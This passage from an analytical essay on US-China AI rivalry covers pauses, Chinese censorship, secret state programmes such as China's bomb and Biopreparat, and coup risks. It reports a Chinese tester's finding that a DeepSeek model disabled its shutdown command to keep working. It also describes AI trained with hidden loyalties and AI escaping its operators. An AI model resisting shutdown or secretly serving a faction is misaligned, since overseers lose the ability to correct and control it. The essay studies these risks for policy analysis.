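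China gains from the pause in this example, but the chip limits continue after it ends. A mutual pause on the same terms would be worse for China because its labs would give up the two-and-a-half-month gain.

American officials have encouraged this suspicion. Before the May summit, Bessent said that the two countries could discuss AI only because the United States was "in the lead", and that he did not think they would be talking if China were as far ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants rules only while they preserve its advantage, and would lose interest if China overtook it. Chinese officials have also recently seen American rules change after companies had adapted to them, as just happened to data centres in South-East Asia.

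The opposing argument is that the side that is behind gains most from a pause. If both countries agreed to train nothing more powerful than the best American model, American labs would have to wait while Chinese labs caught up. Eight months later the gap would be gone, at least in what the models could do. China would also have had time to improve its chips, because a limit on training wouldn't stop it from building factories. Trump seems to believe something like this. According to Al Bayan, he told reporters after the September summit that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. That is hard to reconcile with his post on the morning of the talks, in which he said China wanted to leave AI as it was. He made both remarks while defending his refusal to slow down, so neither is good evidence of what Xi said.

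Qian doubts that a slowdown would help China much. Chinese labs are short of advanced chips and memory, and she argues that the country's abundant electricity cannot make up for this. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and most top Chinese-born researchers in the United States have stayed there. Qian is responding to Americans who fear that slowing down would let China win, but if she is right, Beijing also has less reason to welcome a pause of a few months. To give China a lead, a pause would need to last until Chinese chips were competitive, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

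Whether a slowdown is a ceiling or a freeze matters more than how long it lasts. A ceiling lets the side that is behind catch up, whereas a freeze preserves the gap by stopping both sides where they are. Amodei's plan lets American labs choose their own pace and uses export controls to protect their lead, so it is neither a ceiling nor a freeze. Beijing's angry reply to the plan therefore doesn't show how it would respond to a ceiling that came with more chips.

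Still, if Chinese leaders thought a ceiling would greatly benefit them, they could have proposed one in 2026 at almost no risk, because Trump would have refused and China would have looked like the more responsible power. The published accounts of Xi's meetings with Trump mention dialogue, misuse and human control, but no pause. A ceiling would eventually require China to open its data centres to foreign inspectors, which its leaders may not have wanted. They may also have thought that they were catching up without one, since Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, though Qian says that broader measures show a larger gap. The simplest explanation is that Beijing did not expect Washington to keep its side of such a deal, and the new chip rule has probably confirmed this view.

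### Why the debate inside China is quiet

Lab employees, senators, parents and state governments in the United States all press for limits on AI, but few people in China do so in public. Real enthusiasm for AI explains some of this difference. In a KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Yaqiu Wang argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that these answers should not be taken at face value, because the government censors much of what people could learn about the risks.

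The censorship is selective. People can complain about scams or lost jobs, and the press widely discussed a court ruling that it was unlawful for a company to dismiss an employee because AI had taken over his work. Criticism of the state's use of AI is much riskier. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, warned that a planned national digital identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors have also removed articles asking whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world. Bob Chen's widely shared post about the chip rule, "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", disappeared too, though it is not clear who took it down.

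China also lacks independent organisations that could turn private worries into a campaign. Under Xi, the authorities have closed independent groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. Founders also keep quiet, having seen what happened to Jack Ma and, more recently, to the executives of Manus. It is hard to imagine a thousand employees of Alibaba and Moonshot signing a letter asking the Party to slow the industry down. Officials would probably care more that the letter was a collective political demand than that it favoured restraint.

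A little technical criticism still gets published. In October, Fangcun AI, a start-up with roots at Tsinghua that tests other companies' models, published a report on a new lightweight DeepSeek model. Fangcun found the model clearly safer than earlier ones, but in some tests, when researchers warned it of a shutdown and gave no clear instructions, it disabled the shutdown command and kept working. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told AFP that DeepSeek now puts much more effort into safety than it announces, and he urged labs to be more open. But Fangcun is one of only a few independent testers in China, and it depends on the goodwill of the industry and the government.

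The lack of public debate in China both helps and hinders restraint. If Xi decided to cap the power of new models, he would not face American-style lawsuits or lobbying campaigns, and he could act within weeks. But hardly anyone outside the party-state can push him towards that decision, so pressure has to come from scientists and officials who already have access to the leadership. Yaqiu Wang adds that Beijing enters negotiations with a single position, while Washington brings its domestic disagreements with it. She warns American negotiators not to mistake the Party's priorities for those of the Chinese people.

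The same silence makes any Chinese promise harder to check. The public learned about several of the American incidents in 2026 because labs, outside researchers and journalists published what they knew. In China, officials could drop a limit on a state lab, and no newspaper, union or member of parliament would be free to report it.

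## Secret state programmes: China's bomb, Soviet biological weapons and state-run AI

A secret state programme is development that a state runs itself and hides from rivals, and usually from its own public. Chinese leaders ran one between 1955 and 1970, when they built atomic and hydrogen bombs, missiles to carry them and a satellite, partly in a town that had been removed from Chinese maps. The Soviet Union went further and expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. If Beijing promised to limit its AI labs and then secretly developed AI beyond those limits, it would be repeating the Soviet deception with a programme organised somewhat like China's bomb programme.

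### Mao's decision and Zhou's commission

According to *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014), Mao Zedong approved a nuclear weapons programme on 15 January 1955, and the Politburo made it official that year. The United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and the crises over Taiwan. The National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, considers the Taiwan crisis of 1955 central to Mao's decisions. In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo, "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing".

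A country is most vulnerable to attack while it is building its first bomb, because its enemies have a reason to strike before it succeeds. Mao therefore had good cause to hide the work from foreigners, apart from the Party's usual secrecy towards its own people.

In October 1957 Moscow promised China a model bomb, and Soviet engineers helped build the main weapons base in Qinghai as a copy of their own closed city, Arzamas-16, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the promise in June 1959. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, attributes this to alarm at Mao, who had said he could accept a nuclear war that killed half of humanity if socialism won. The last Soviet nuclear advisers left by August 1960, but Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, conclude that they had already helped China set up a nuclear industry and left far too late to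 stop it.

At least 30 million people starved during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, and Zhao writes that the leaders kept paying for the bomb despite widespread opposition among officials. On 16 July 1961 the Party's Central Committee ordered other ministries to hand over people and facilities to the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry. The order, translated by the Wilson Center as *Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Decision with respect to Several Issues* (1961), transferred 86 senior researchers and engineers, 14 factory and mine directors and Party secretaries, about 50 medical specialists, a team of skilled shaft miners, two technical schools and a large sanatorium. To protect secrecy, all the ministry's freight had to travel as military cargo.

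In November 1962 the leadership created a special commission of 15 to speed up work on the bomb. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, and the other members were seven vice-premiers and seven ministers, according to Hui Zhang's *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (2024). With so many ministers on the commission, the nuclear ministry no longer had to ask each of the other ministries separately for steel or instruments. John Lewis and Xue Litai traced this organisation in the standard history of the project. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *China Builds the Bomb*, they found that Soviet help was critical in the early stages but that the Chinese did most of the work themselves.

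| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 1955 | Mao approves the nuclear programme |
| June 1959 | Moscow withdraws its promise of a model bomb |
| November 1962 | Zhou's special commission begins work |
| 16 October 1964 | First atomic bomb |
| 27 October 1966 | First test of a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead |
| 28 December 1966 | First test of a hydrogen bomb design |
| 17 June 1967 | First full-scale hydrogen bomb |
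| 24 April 1970 | First satellite |

### What the secrecy achieved

The weapons base, Plant 221, stood on a grassland 11,000 feet above sea level. It vanished from Chinese maps in 1958 and at its peak held up to 30,000 scientists, workers and guards, according to The Independent's *Plant 221*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Officials had first expelled the Tibetan and Mongolian herders who lived there. The plant's museum says the herders left voluntarily, but Yin Shusheng, a police officer who investigated the clearances in 1963, wrote that officials forced out up to 9,000 people with a day or so to prepare, and that hundreds died on the way. His superiors ignored his report, and he published his account in 2012.

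Most people at the plant did not know they were making a bomb until China announced the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Factory' emerges from cloud of secrecy*. Only a few leaders knew the timing. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion*, dated 21 September 1964, the premier asked Mao to choose between three plans. China could test that autumn, which needed at least 20 days' preparation, wait until the following spring and test an air-dropped bomb as well, or delay for strategic reasons until a second set of bases was ready.

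Mao chose the earliest date for the test, saying the bomb was meant to scare people. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an excerpt from a book by the political scientist Taylor Fravel, reports that Zhou restricted knowledge of the date to eight leaders and chose code words for phone calls. The bomb was "Miss Qiu", the tower was her dressing table and the detonator was her braid.

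American intelligence knew about the programme anyway. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) records that in July 1963 analysts had aerial photographs of several sites but admitted to substantial gaps in their information. They thought they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou, but later doubted that it had run long enough to supply a bomb. They could not identify another source of bomb material because they had misjudged the plant at Lanzhou, which was enriching uranium. Secretary of State Dean Rusk still announced in late September 1964 that China might test a bomb soon.

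Secrecy therefore hid China's progress and how it was making the material, but not the project itself. This still helped China, because officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had discussed attacking its nuclear sites, and poor information made an attack harder to plan. After the test, China had no reason to hide that it had a bomb, since a weapon kept secret cannot deter an attack. Beijing announced the explosion the same day and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It had also openly refused to join the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, so the secret programme broke no promise.

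The Party's control of information hindered its scientists. When the hydrogen bomb team ran out of ideas, it needed special permission to borrow foreign newspapers from a Beijing library. Zhang describes researchers searching every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945 for clues. They found one sentence, which praised a "brilliant idea" by the physicist Edward Teller without explaining it. They worked out the principle themselves in 1965.

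Other harms lasted much longer. Soldiers at the Lop Nur test site never learned about the radiation risks, probably because of secrecy, and officials later silenced many who sought medical care. A Japanese professor, Jun Takada, estimated that fallout from Chinese tests had killed at least 190,000 people. Hui Zhang's later book places the largest explosions at altitudes of about 3,000 metres, with one at around 2,000, high enough to produce far less fallout than Takada assumed. Zhao blames any foreign exaggeration of the harm entirely on Beijing's secrecy.

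The secrecy also keeps senior officials uninformed. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, told a conference that launching missiles on warning of an attack would contradict China's no-first-use policy. According to Zhao, Fu apparently did not know the army was pursuing that capability. A government that cannot brief its own arms negotiator will struggle to make credible promises about a hidden programme, even if its leaders mean to keep them.

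China limited its arsenal for decades. Zhao thinks this was mostly because the country was poor, and quotes Mao's remark that there was little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Deng Xiaoping's choices are harder to explain by poverty alone. His government stopped work on two types of tactical warhead and decided not to deploy a neutron bomb that its scientists had developed by 1988, though no treaty required either decision. Under Xi the arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 in 2025, by American estimates, with no public debate in China and little input from many of its nuclear experts.

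### The Cultural Revolution reaches the scientists

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign to purge the Party, and rival groups of radicals fought for control of ministries, factories and schools. The weapons programme had the leadership's highest priority, but its workers were obvious targets because many senior scientists had trained in the West and the nuclear base had been a joint project with the Soviets, whom Mao now regarded as enemies.

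The missile industry belonged to the Seventh Ministry of Machine Building, where two factions called 915 and 916 fought each other. According to a 1967 account hosted by the Marxists Internet Archive, the ministry's Party leaders met at the minister's home on 16 January and agreed to hand power to 916, and the propaganda chief gave the group his own work notebooks. The writers despised 916 and wanted to show that the old leadership was behind it, so their account needs caution. But if they were right about the notebooks, one of China's most secret ministries was passing internal papers to a political faction.

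Zhou had once listed Yao Tongbin, a rocket materials specialist, among the valuable experts China had won back from abroad. Members of a faction beat Yao to death in June 1968. Zhou then ordered the authorities to draw up a list of scientists to protect.

Conditions at Plant 221 became even worse. Zhao writes that about 80% of the managers and 90% of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians were persecuted between 1969 and 1971. Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked there, told the New York Times that interrogators detained about 4,000 people, and that about 50 of them were executed, were beaten to death or killed themselves. These figures are one veteran's account. Wei has also written a fictionalised memoir, but Zhao finds that its main events match the historical record. The charges often involved imaginary spy rings and sabotage groups, which were easy to allege in a place where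 nobody could explain their work to outsiders.

The damage to the weapons themselves is harder to judge. China tested its hydrogen bomb a year ahead of the 1968 target and launched a satellite in 1970. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* says that preparations for the dangerous missile test of October 1966 began after an ordinary meeting of military leaders, and rejects a claim that radicals pushed the test through. Erickson credits Zhou, Marshal Nie Rongzhen and a few other protectors with keeping the missile and satellite work on track, while the aircraft industry, which had weaker patrons, fell into disarray.

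But most of these successes came before the worst persecution at Plant 221. The Federation of American Scientists describes a slowdown in nuclear development that China had overcome only by 1980. The missile that could reach the United States first flew in 1971 and made its first full-range flight in 1980. Factional fighting was probably one cause of the delay, but the leadership under Deng also underfunded the missile.

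High rank protected people no better than expertise did. Zhou's *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), which reported that the bomb was ready, went to Mao and seven other leaders. By the end of 1971 six of those seven had died or been purged, and only Nie had kept his freedom throughout. Liu Shaoqi and He Long had died in custody, and Mao had purged Deng, Peng Zhen and Luo Ruiqing. Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, had died in a plane crash as he fled after an alleged plot to kill Mao.

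### Biopreparat and the treaty the Soviets broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs as weapons. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and joined the United States and Britain as one of its official custodians. The treaty took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the fullest history of what followed. It draws on interviews with former participants and papers from a Central Committee official.

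Soviet leaders were planning a larger biological weapons programme while their diplomats were promising to have none. In 1973–74 the government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. A general ran it, the defence ministry was its main customer, and its institutes worked on making plague, anthrax and other germs more resistant to treatment. Biopreparat also made real medicines, so an outsider visiting one of its factories could have seen just a medicine plant. Many junior employees knew only a cover story.

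Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992. He estimated that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people, about half the Soviet programme's workforce. He had earlier run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which by his account could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in about 220 days of wartime operation. Some specialists doubt Alibek's claims about the most advanced weapons. The scale of the programme is better established, because other insiders described it and American officials later visited Stepnogorsk.

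The worst known accident happened in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from an army facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The facility was not part of Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records, but two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues worked out where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and animals had died further along the same line, a pattern that meat sold around the city could not have produced.

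Washington had publicly suspected a leak since 1980 but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the organisation had existed for about 15 years. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the programme had continued after the treaty and banned it. He also acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the region's Party chief. Foreign inspectors have never seen Russia's main military biological laboratories.

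Leitenberg and Zilinskas give several reasons for the decision. Soviet officials did not believe the United States had really ended its own programme, which President Richard Nixon had renounced in 1969. Without inspections, the risk of exposure seemed small. Ambitious scientists also wanted money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that the country had fallen behind in molecular biology and that military research could help it catch up. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found much less evidence of a clear plan to use the weapons in a war.

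Regime security explains little of this, since Biopreparat did nothing obvious to keep the Soviet Party in power. The leaders wanted a hedge because they distrusted the Americans, and it grew so large partly because the scientists lobbied for it. Both conditions could recur with AI. Beijing would probably doubt any American promise to slow down, and a state institute that was behind the private labs would have good reason to tell leaders that it could catch up with more money.

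The Soviet leaders also had trouble ending their biological weapons programme. Alibek says he drafted an order for Mikhail Gorbachev to end the work in 1990, and that Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, added a paragraph telling the organisation to keep its plants ready to resume production. Alibek is the main source for this story. If it is true, very few people around Gorbachev could have noticed the change, because the programme was secret.

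### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists use the term "guardianship dilemma" for a problem every ruler has with his soldiers. An army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to remove him, but if he keeps it weak, he may lose a war or fail to put down an uprising.

Better weapons can make a coup more attractive to the officers who receive them. Suppose a group of officers values ruling the country at 100 and staying loyal at 30. To succeed in a coup, they must topple the ruler, with probability *p*, and then hold off whatever enemy he had hired them to fight, with probability *q*. Ignoring punishment, a coup has the higher expected value when *p* × *q* × 100 is more than 30. A weak force with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5 can expect only 15 from a coup, so it stays loyal. If the ruler buys better weapons and both probabilities rise to 0.8, a coup is worth 64.

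Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev (2015), however, argue that a serious foreign threat tends to make soldiers loyal. In the example, if the enemy is so dangerous that even the stronger force has only a 0.3 chance of holding it off, a coup is worth 24 and the officers stay in barracks, because they don't want to take over a war they would probably lose. The danger of a coup comes when the ruler and officers disagree about the threat, since a ruler who thinks the enemy is formidable may arm officers who privately know that it is not.

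Secrecy makes such a disagreement more likely. The officers who run a hidden programme usually know more than the leader about their own strength and the rival's. They also have a motive to exaggerate the rival's strength, because they get more money when the leader fears the rival.

Rulers reduce the chance of a coup by paying officers well, dividing power between competing forces, moving commanders around and planting informers. The Chinese Communist Party also uses political commissars, who share command with military officers at each level. But these methods tend to make an army worse at fighting, because units that spy on each other don't cooperate well.

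Xi has also relied on purges. In 2023 he replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's nuclear missiles, and that October he dismissed his defence minister. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the army. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The army's newspaper accused the two men of seriously undermining the system that gives Xi the final word on military matters. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the allegations against Zhang included leaking nuclear secrets to the United States.

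Corruption may explain much of this. The Rocket Force had spent heavily on new missiles and silos, and secret budgets are easy to steal from because few people can check them. But corruption was common in the army long before 2023, so it does not explain why Xi singled out these men when he did. The newspaper's accusation suggests that he also doubted their obedience. He now has less reason to assume that a powerful new weapon would be safe in the army's hands, although he may trust the replacements he chose.

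### Who would control a secret AI programme

Nuclear weapons are of little use in a coup, because they cannot help a general arrest the Politburo and he needs many people's cooperation to launch one. Advanced AI might be much more useful to plotters. It could read officials' messages, identify who was wavering, take over communications and fabricate orders.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the help of many people, and plotters have often failed because soldiers or civil servants refused to obey. If AI systems could do that work, the plotters would need far fewer helpers. Davidson and his co-authors identify three routes:

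- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state or commander could install systems in the army or government that obey him instead of the law.
- **Hidden loyalty.** The people who train a model could make it serve them secretly while it appears to serve the state, and ordinary testing might not reveal this.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the strongest systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, carry out cyberattacks or design weapons before anyone else could respond.

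A secret programme would make the last two routes easier. Outside researchers could not test the model for hidden loyalties, and the programme's own managers would control most of what the leader heard about it. If the army ran it, its officers would control both the model and the troops. The MSS has few troops, but monitoring officials is part of its job, and it could do so more thoroughly with a model that nobody else had.

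Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments audit models for hidden loyalties, set written rules for AI use, and share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. Xi could adopt some of these measures without democratic reform. He could put the programme under a Party commission, as Mao's leadership did with the bomb, and chair it himself, or he could have the army and the MSS run separate programmes that check on each other. Running two programmes would take twice the chips and engineers, and China is already short of advanced chips. More auditors would also increase the risk of leaks.

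This danger might not make Xi hold back, because AI could remove the guardianship dilemma for him. A system that reliably obeyed Xi would protect him without the ambitions that can make a general a rival. Davidson and his co-authors count heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize or extend power. Xi may find such a system especially attractive because he has dismissed so many of his own commanders.

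But Xi could not easily check the model's loyalty. He would depend on engineers to tell him whom it served, and they might be mistaken or lying. The model could also pursue aims that none of them had intended. A careful leader would have reason to limit how much power any AI system had over the army or police, whether the state or a company had built it. He could do this without limiting what the labs train, and the same is true of heeding Harari's warning about dictators.

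The argument also concerns systems much more capable than those security services use today. Current AI agents can break into computers, but they cannot replace the guards around the leadership compound in Beijing. Xi may reasonably think he has time to solve the problem after China has caught up.

### State-led general AI in the open

Chinese officials openly promote state-led development of general AI. Under what they call the "new national system", the state sets goals and gathers institutes, universities and companies to reach them. The phrase updates an older "national system" that officials associate with the bomb and the satellite. The main difference is that companies now do much of the work, whereas Zhou's ministries had no private sector.

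The bomb programme's veterans helped to carry its methods into peacetime. In March 1986 four senior scientists, most of them from the weapons and space programmes, wrote to Deng to urge a national effort in advanced technology. Their letter led to the 863 Programme, which funded computing and robots among other fields. Evan Feigenbaum's *China's Techno-Warriors* describes this history. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2003), the book sets out to explain why a military approach to technology, developed in a period of great danger, survived when China had become unusually safe. Its survival suggests that foreign threats alone do not keep such programmes going, and that the people and institutions that run them have their own reasons to continue.

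Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, lists many of the current projects:

| Year | Who | What |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | City of Beijing and the science and education ministries | Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles |
| 2023 | City of Beijing | Shared computing power and open training datasets; money for research on large models |
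| 2023 | Anhui province | Three-year plan for general AI, with subsidies for winners of a contest that drew more than 300 teams |
| 2024 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | A centre for the software that general AI needs |
| April 2025 | Shanghai | Funding calls in five areas, including robots and brain-inspired systems |
| August 2025 | State Council | AI+ plan to spread AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 |

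Johnson reads these projects as one strategy in which the Party pursues general AI and its use in industry together. The cities' documents support this reading, since they name general AI as a goal. His case is weaker for the AI+ plan, because most of what he quotes from it is about scientific research, factories and public services, and he describes the abilities it promotes as "AGI-adjacent". Local officials also have a reason to attach a fashionable term to projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Inner Mongolia, for example, held a general AI contest in a city better known for its data centres.

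Others expect the Party's caution to slow the effort. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) calls the Party's obsession with security "a straitjacket it chooses to wear". The article predates DeepSeek's R1 model, which showed in January 2025 how far a Chinese lab could get under such constraints. But it does identify a tension that money cannot remove. The Party wants breakthroughs that disrupt the economy but not the unemployment that might follow.

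So far, private labs have produced China's best-known models, and the state has contributed money and influence, including its share of DeepSeek's funding. The state institutes in Johnson's list do other kinds of work. Zhu's institute, for example, aims to build agents with basic human mental abilities, using a different approach from the large language models that made DeepSeek famous. Beijing could still restrict private labs while building its own AI, as it banned private currencies while developing the digital yuan, but it would start behind the companies it restricted.

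Military work is partly visible too. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* describes Qiyuan Lab, a Beijing AI laboratory led by a major general. It also reports that Chinese researchers adapted Meta's open model Llama into ChatBIT, a military tool for intelligence analysis and mission support. The Chinese army would have had less need for this in 2024 if it had already been running a leading model of its own, though separate teams often use whatever is available.

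If Beijing wanted a state programme to overtake the companies, it would have to move their engineers and chips into that programme, in something like the transfers of 1961. Moving people into secret work can leave a trace. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be building a bomb. The Jamestown Foundation drew a similar inference about Qiyuan Lab from weaker evidence. Most of the lab's staff do not seem to mention their employer on recruitment sites, which suggests that some of its work is sensitive.

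## When these motives sustain restraint and when they favour secret development

No public evidence shows that Beijing is secretly training models more powerful than those of its companies. It has little need to, because nobody has asked it to stop AI development. Beijing would be tempted to if it promised to limit its labs. The leadership's past limits give some idea of what it would do then.

### The cases side by side

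Unemployment can also threaten the Party. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, describes how taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city in 2024 to restrict Baidu's driverless taxis. The authorities then froze the company's approvals for new vehicles and its expansion into other cities for several months.

The last two rows of the table concern limits on a state's own weapons.

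| Case | Main motive | Kind of limit | Cost, and who paid | Leakage | Did the state keep its own version? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot licensing, from 2023 | Control of information | Output | Compliance work, light for large labs | Users can retrain downloaded models | Yes, in effect, because in-house systems are exempt |
| Crackdown on technology companies, 2020–22 | Fear of rival power, alongside real financial, antitrust and data problems | Ownership | Huge market losses for founders and investors; fewer start-ups | Little | It took small stakes with vetoes |
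| Bitcoin mining ban, 2021 | Saving energy; control of money | Ban on an activity, the closest precedent for a capability limit | Miners lost their business and China lost its lead | About 12% of world mining was still in China in June 2026 | No sign of state mining, but it kept blockchain and the digital yuan |
| Freeze on driverless taxis, 2024 | Jobs and public order | Output | Baidu lost several months of growth | None reported | Not relevant |
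| Manus order, 2026 | Keeping know-how in China | Ownership | Founders and investors lost a $2 billion sale | Meta may have kept some know-how | Not relevant |
| Draft export controls, 2026 | Protecting a national asset | Transfer | Some foreign licensing income | Online access is exempt; open weights get automatic licences | Yes, because no limit applies at home |
| Weaker hacking skills in released models, 2026 | Fear of misuse; the coming export ban | Output | Some loss of usefulness | Older models are still in circulation | Unknown |
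| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | Treaty promise | Ban on development | None, since the state broke the promise | Total | Yes, and it expanded the programme |
| China's neutron bomb, 1988 | Unclear; probably low priority | Decision not to deploy | The army went without the weapon | None known | It had already developed the weapon |

No foreign government asked for any of the limits on Chinese companies. Companies, investors and miners bore most of the cost directly. Slower growth also hurt the leadership, which retreated from the crackdown when the loss became serious. None of these limits took away a tool that the army or the security services relied on.

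Leakage depended largely on what officials had to control. They could see who held Ant's votes because companies must disclose who controls them, but miners could hide their machines, and anyone can copy published weights.

The mining ban is unusual because the state gave up the activity itself. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, suggests why this was easy. Beijing thinks wide access to cryptocurrency would compete with ordinary finance and weaken its hold over people's savings, but it also wants to adopt blockchain early. It could ban mining without giving up blockchain. Threatening and useful capabilities are much harder to separate in AI, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help either a defender or an attacker.

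Whether the state could obtain versions of these models with stronger hacking skills depends on how the labs weakened those skills. Li Xiaojian of the testing company Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good, though imperfect, method. A lab that did this before training would have no more capable original to hand over. If it instead trained the skills out afterwards, the original probably still exists.

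### Which motives apply to the state itself

The cases suggest that fear of uncensored information and powerful founders leads Beijing to limit private labs, but not to stop its own institutes. On this hypothesis, only fear of AI that nobody can control gives leaders a reason to go without the technology altogether.

The Chinese cases fit the first half well. The chatbot rules exempt anything the public does not use, and the crackdown on technology companies gave the state more influence over them. There is evidence against the second half, but it is largely untested because officials have warned about loss of control without yet limiting what a lab may train.

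A state can forgo a technology simply because it expects little benefit from it. Beijing gave up Bitcoin mining, which offered the state little, and decided against deploying the neutron bomb, which Deng's government evidently thought it could manage without. It did not fear losing control of either technology. Beijing would forgo advanced AI for the same reason only if its leaders came to think that it was overrated, or that the models they already had were good enough.

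The Soviet biological weapons programme counts against the hypothesis. After the deadly anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the state continued the work for more than a decade. Officials had direct evidence that they could lose control of the weapon, but they hid the accident and presumably thought that better precautions would be enough. The comparison is not exact, because an anthrax leak threatens only the people downwind, whereas an AI that escaped its operators could threaten the leaders themselves. Still, the Soviet case suggests that a frightening accident at a Chinese lab might lead to more secrecy instead of a halt.

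The Party's fear of rival power extends beyond private business and could also restrain a secret state AI programme, whose managers could threaten Xi as much as any company founder. This is an example of the guardianship dilemma, the danger that whoever holds a ruler's best weapons will use them against him. Xi would be more likely to respond by dividing the programme or supervising it closely than by abandoning it.

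Unemployment also affects the state's own projects, since a driver who loses his job to a robot has the same grievance whoever owns it. Scanlon argues that the Party depends on a tacit bargain in which people accept its rule in return for rising living standards. An industry representative also told her that Meituan had limited its delivery vehicles under government pressure to protect its couriers. Concern about unemployment restricts how quickly companies put AI to work, but gives officials no reason to stop a lab from training a more powerful model.

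### An illustrative model of the choice

A simple model can show how these considerations combine. Suppose that China has agreed with the United States to limit its labs, and its leaders are considering a hidden programme that would break the limit. Secret development pays if

g > p·c + q·D + r·H

- *g* is the gain from the programme, compared with keeping the limit.
- *p* is the chance that rivals discover it, and *c* is the cost if they do.
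- *q* is the chance that people lose control of the AI, and *D* is the damage if they do.
- *r* is the chance that the programme's managers turn on the leaders, and *H* is the harm if they do.

These values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The gain is 100. With *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 150, the expected loss from discovery is 45. With *r* = 0.04 and *H* = 500, the expected loss from disloyal managers is 20. That leaves a net gain of 35. If *D* = 1,000, the risk of losing control cancels this net gain when *q* reaches 35 ÷ 1,000, or 3.5%. Restraint is self-enforcing above that figure.

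If the United States is already racing, the gain from the programme rises to 200 because falling behind would be damaging. There is also no agreement to break, so discovery carries no penalty. The only remaining loss is the 20 units for disloyal managers, and leaders hold back only if *q* exceeds 18%.

| Assumptions | Restraint holds if *q* is above |
| --- | --- |
| Starting values, with an agreement in force | 3.5% |
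| Rival already racing (*g* = 200, *c* = 0) | 18% |
| Discovery twice as likely (*p* = 0.6) | Any value, even zero |
| Leaders sure of their managers (*r* = 0) | 5.5% |
| Leaders confident that they could contain an escaped AI (*D* = 200) | 17.5% |
| Rival racing, and leaders confident of containment | 90% |

All of these are the leaders' estimates, which may be badly wrong. Two governments with the same evidence could make opposite choices because only one of them is confident it could shut its AI down.

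The gain from secret development depends partly on what leaders want AI for. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers were more focused on efficient models, wide adoption and robots than on reaching AGI quickly. A secret programme does little for adoption, so it has modest value to leaders with those priorities. But Chan attributes this focus partly to shortages of chips and capital, and it could change if those eased.

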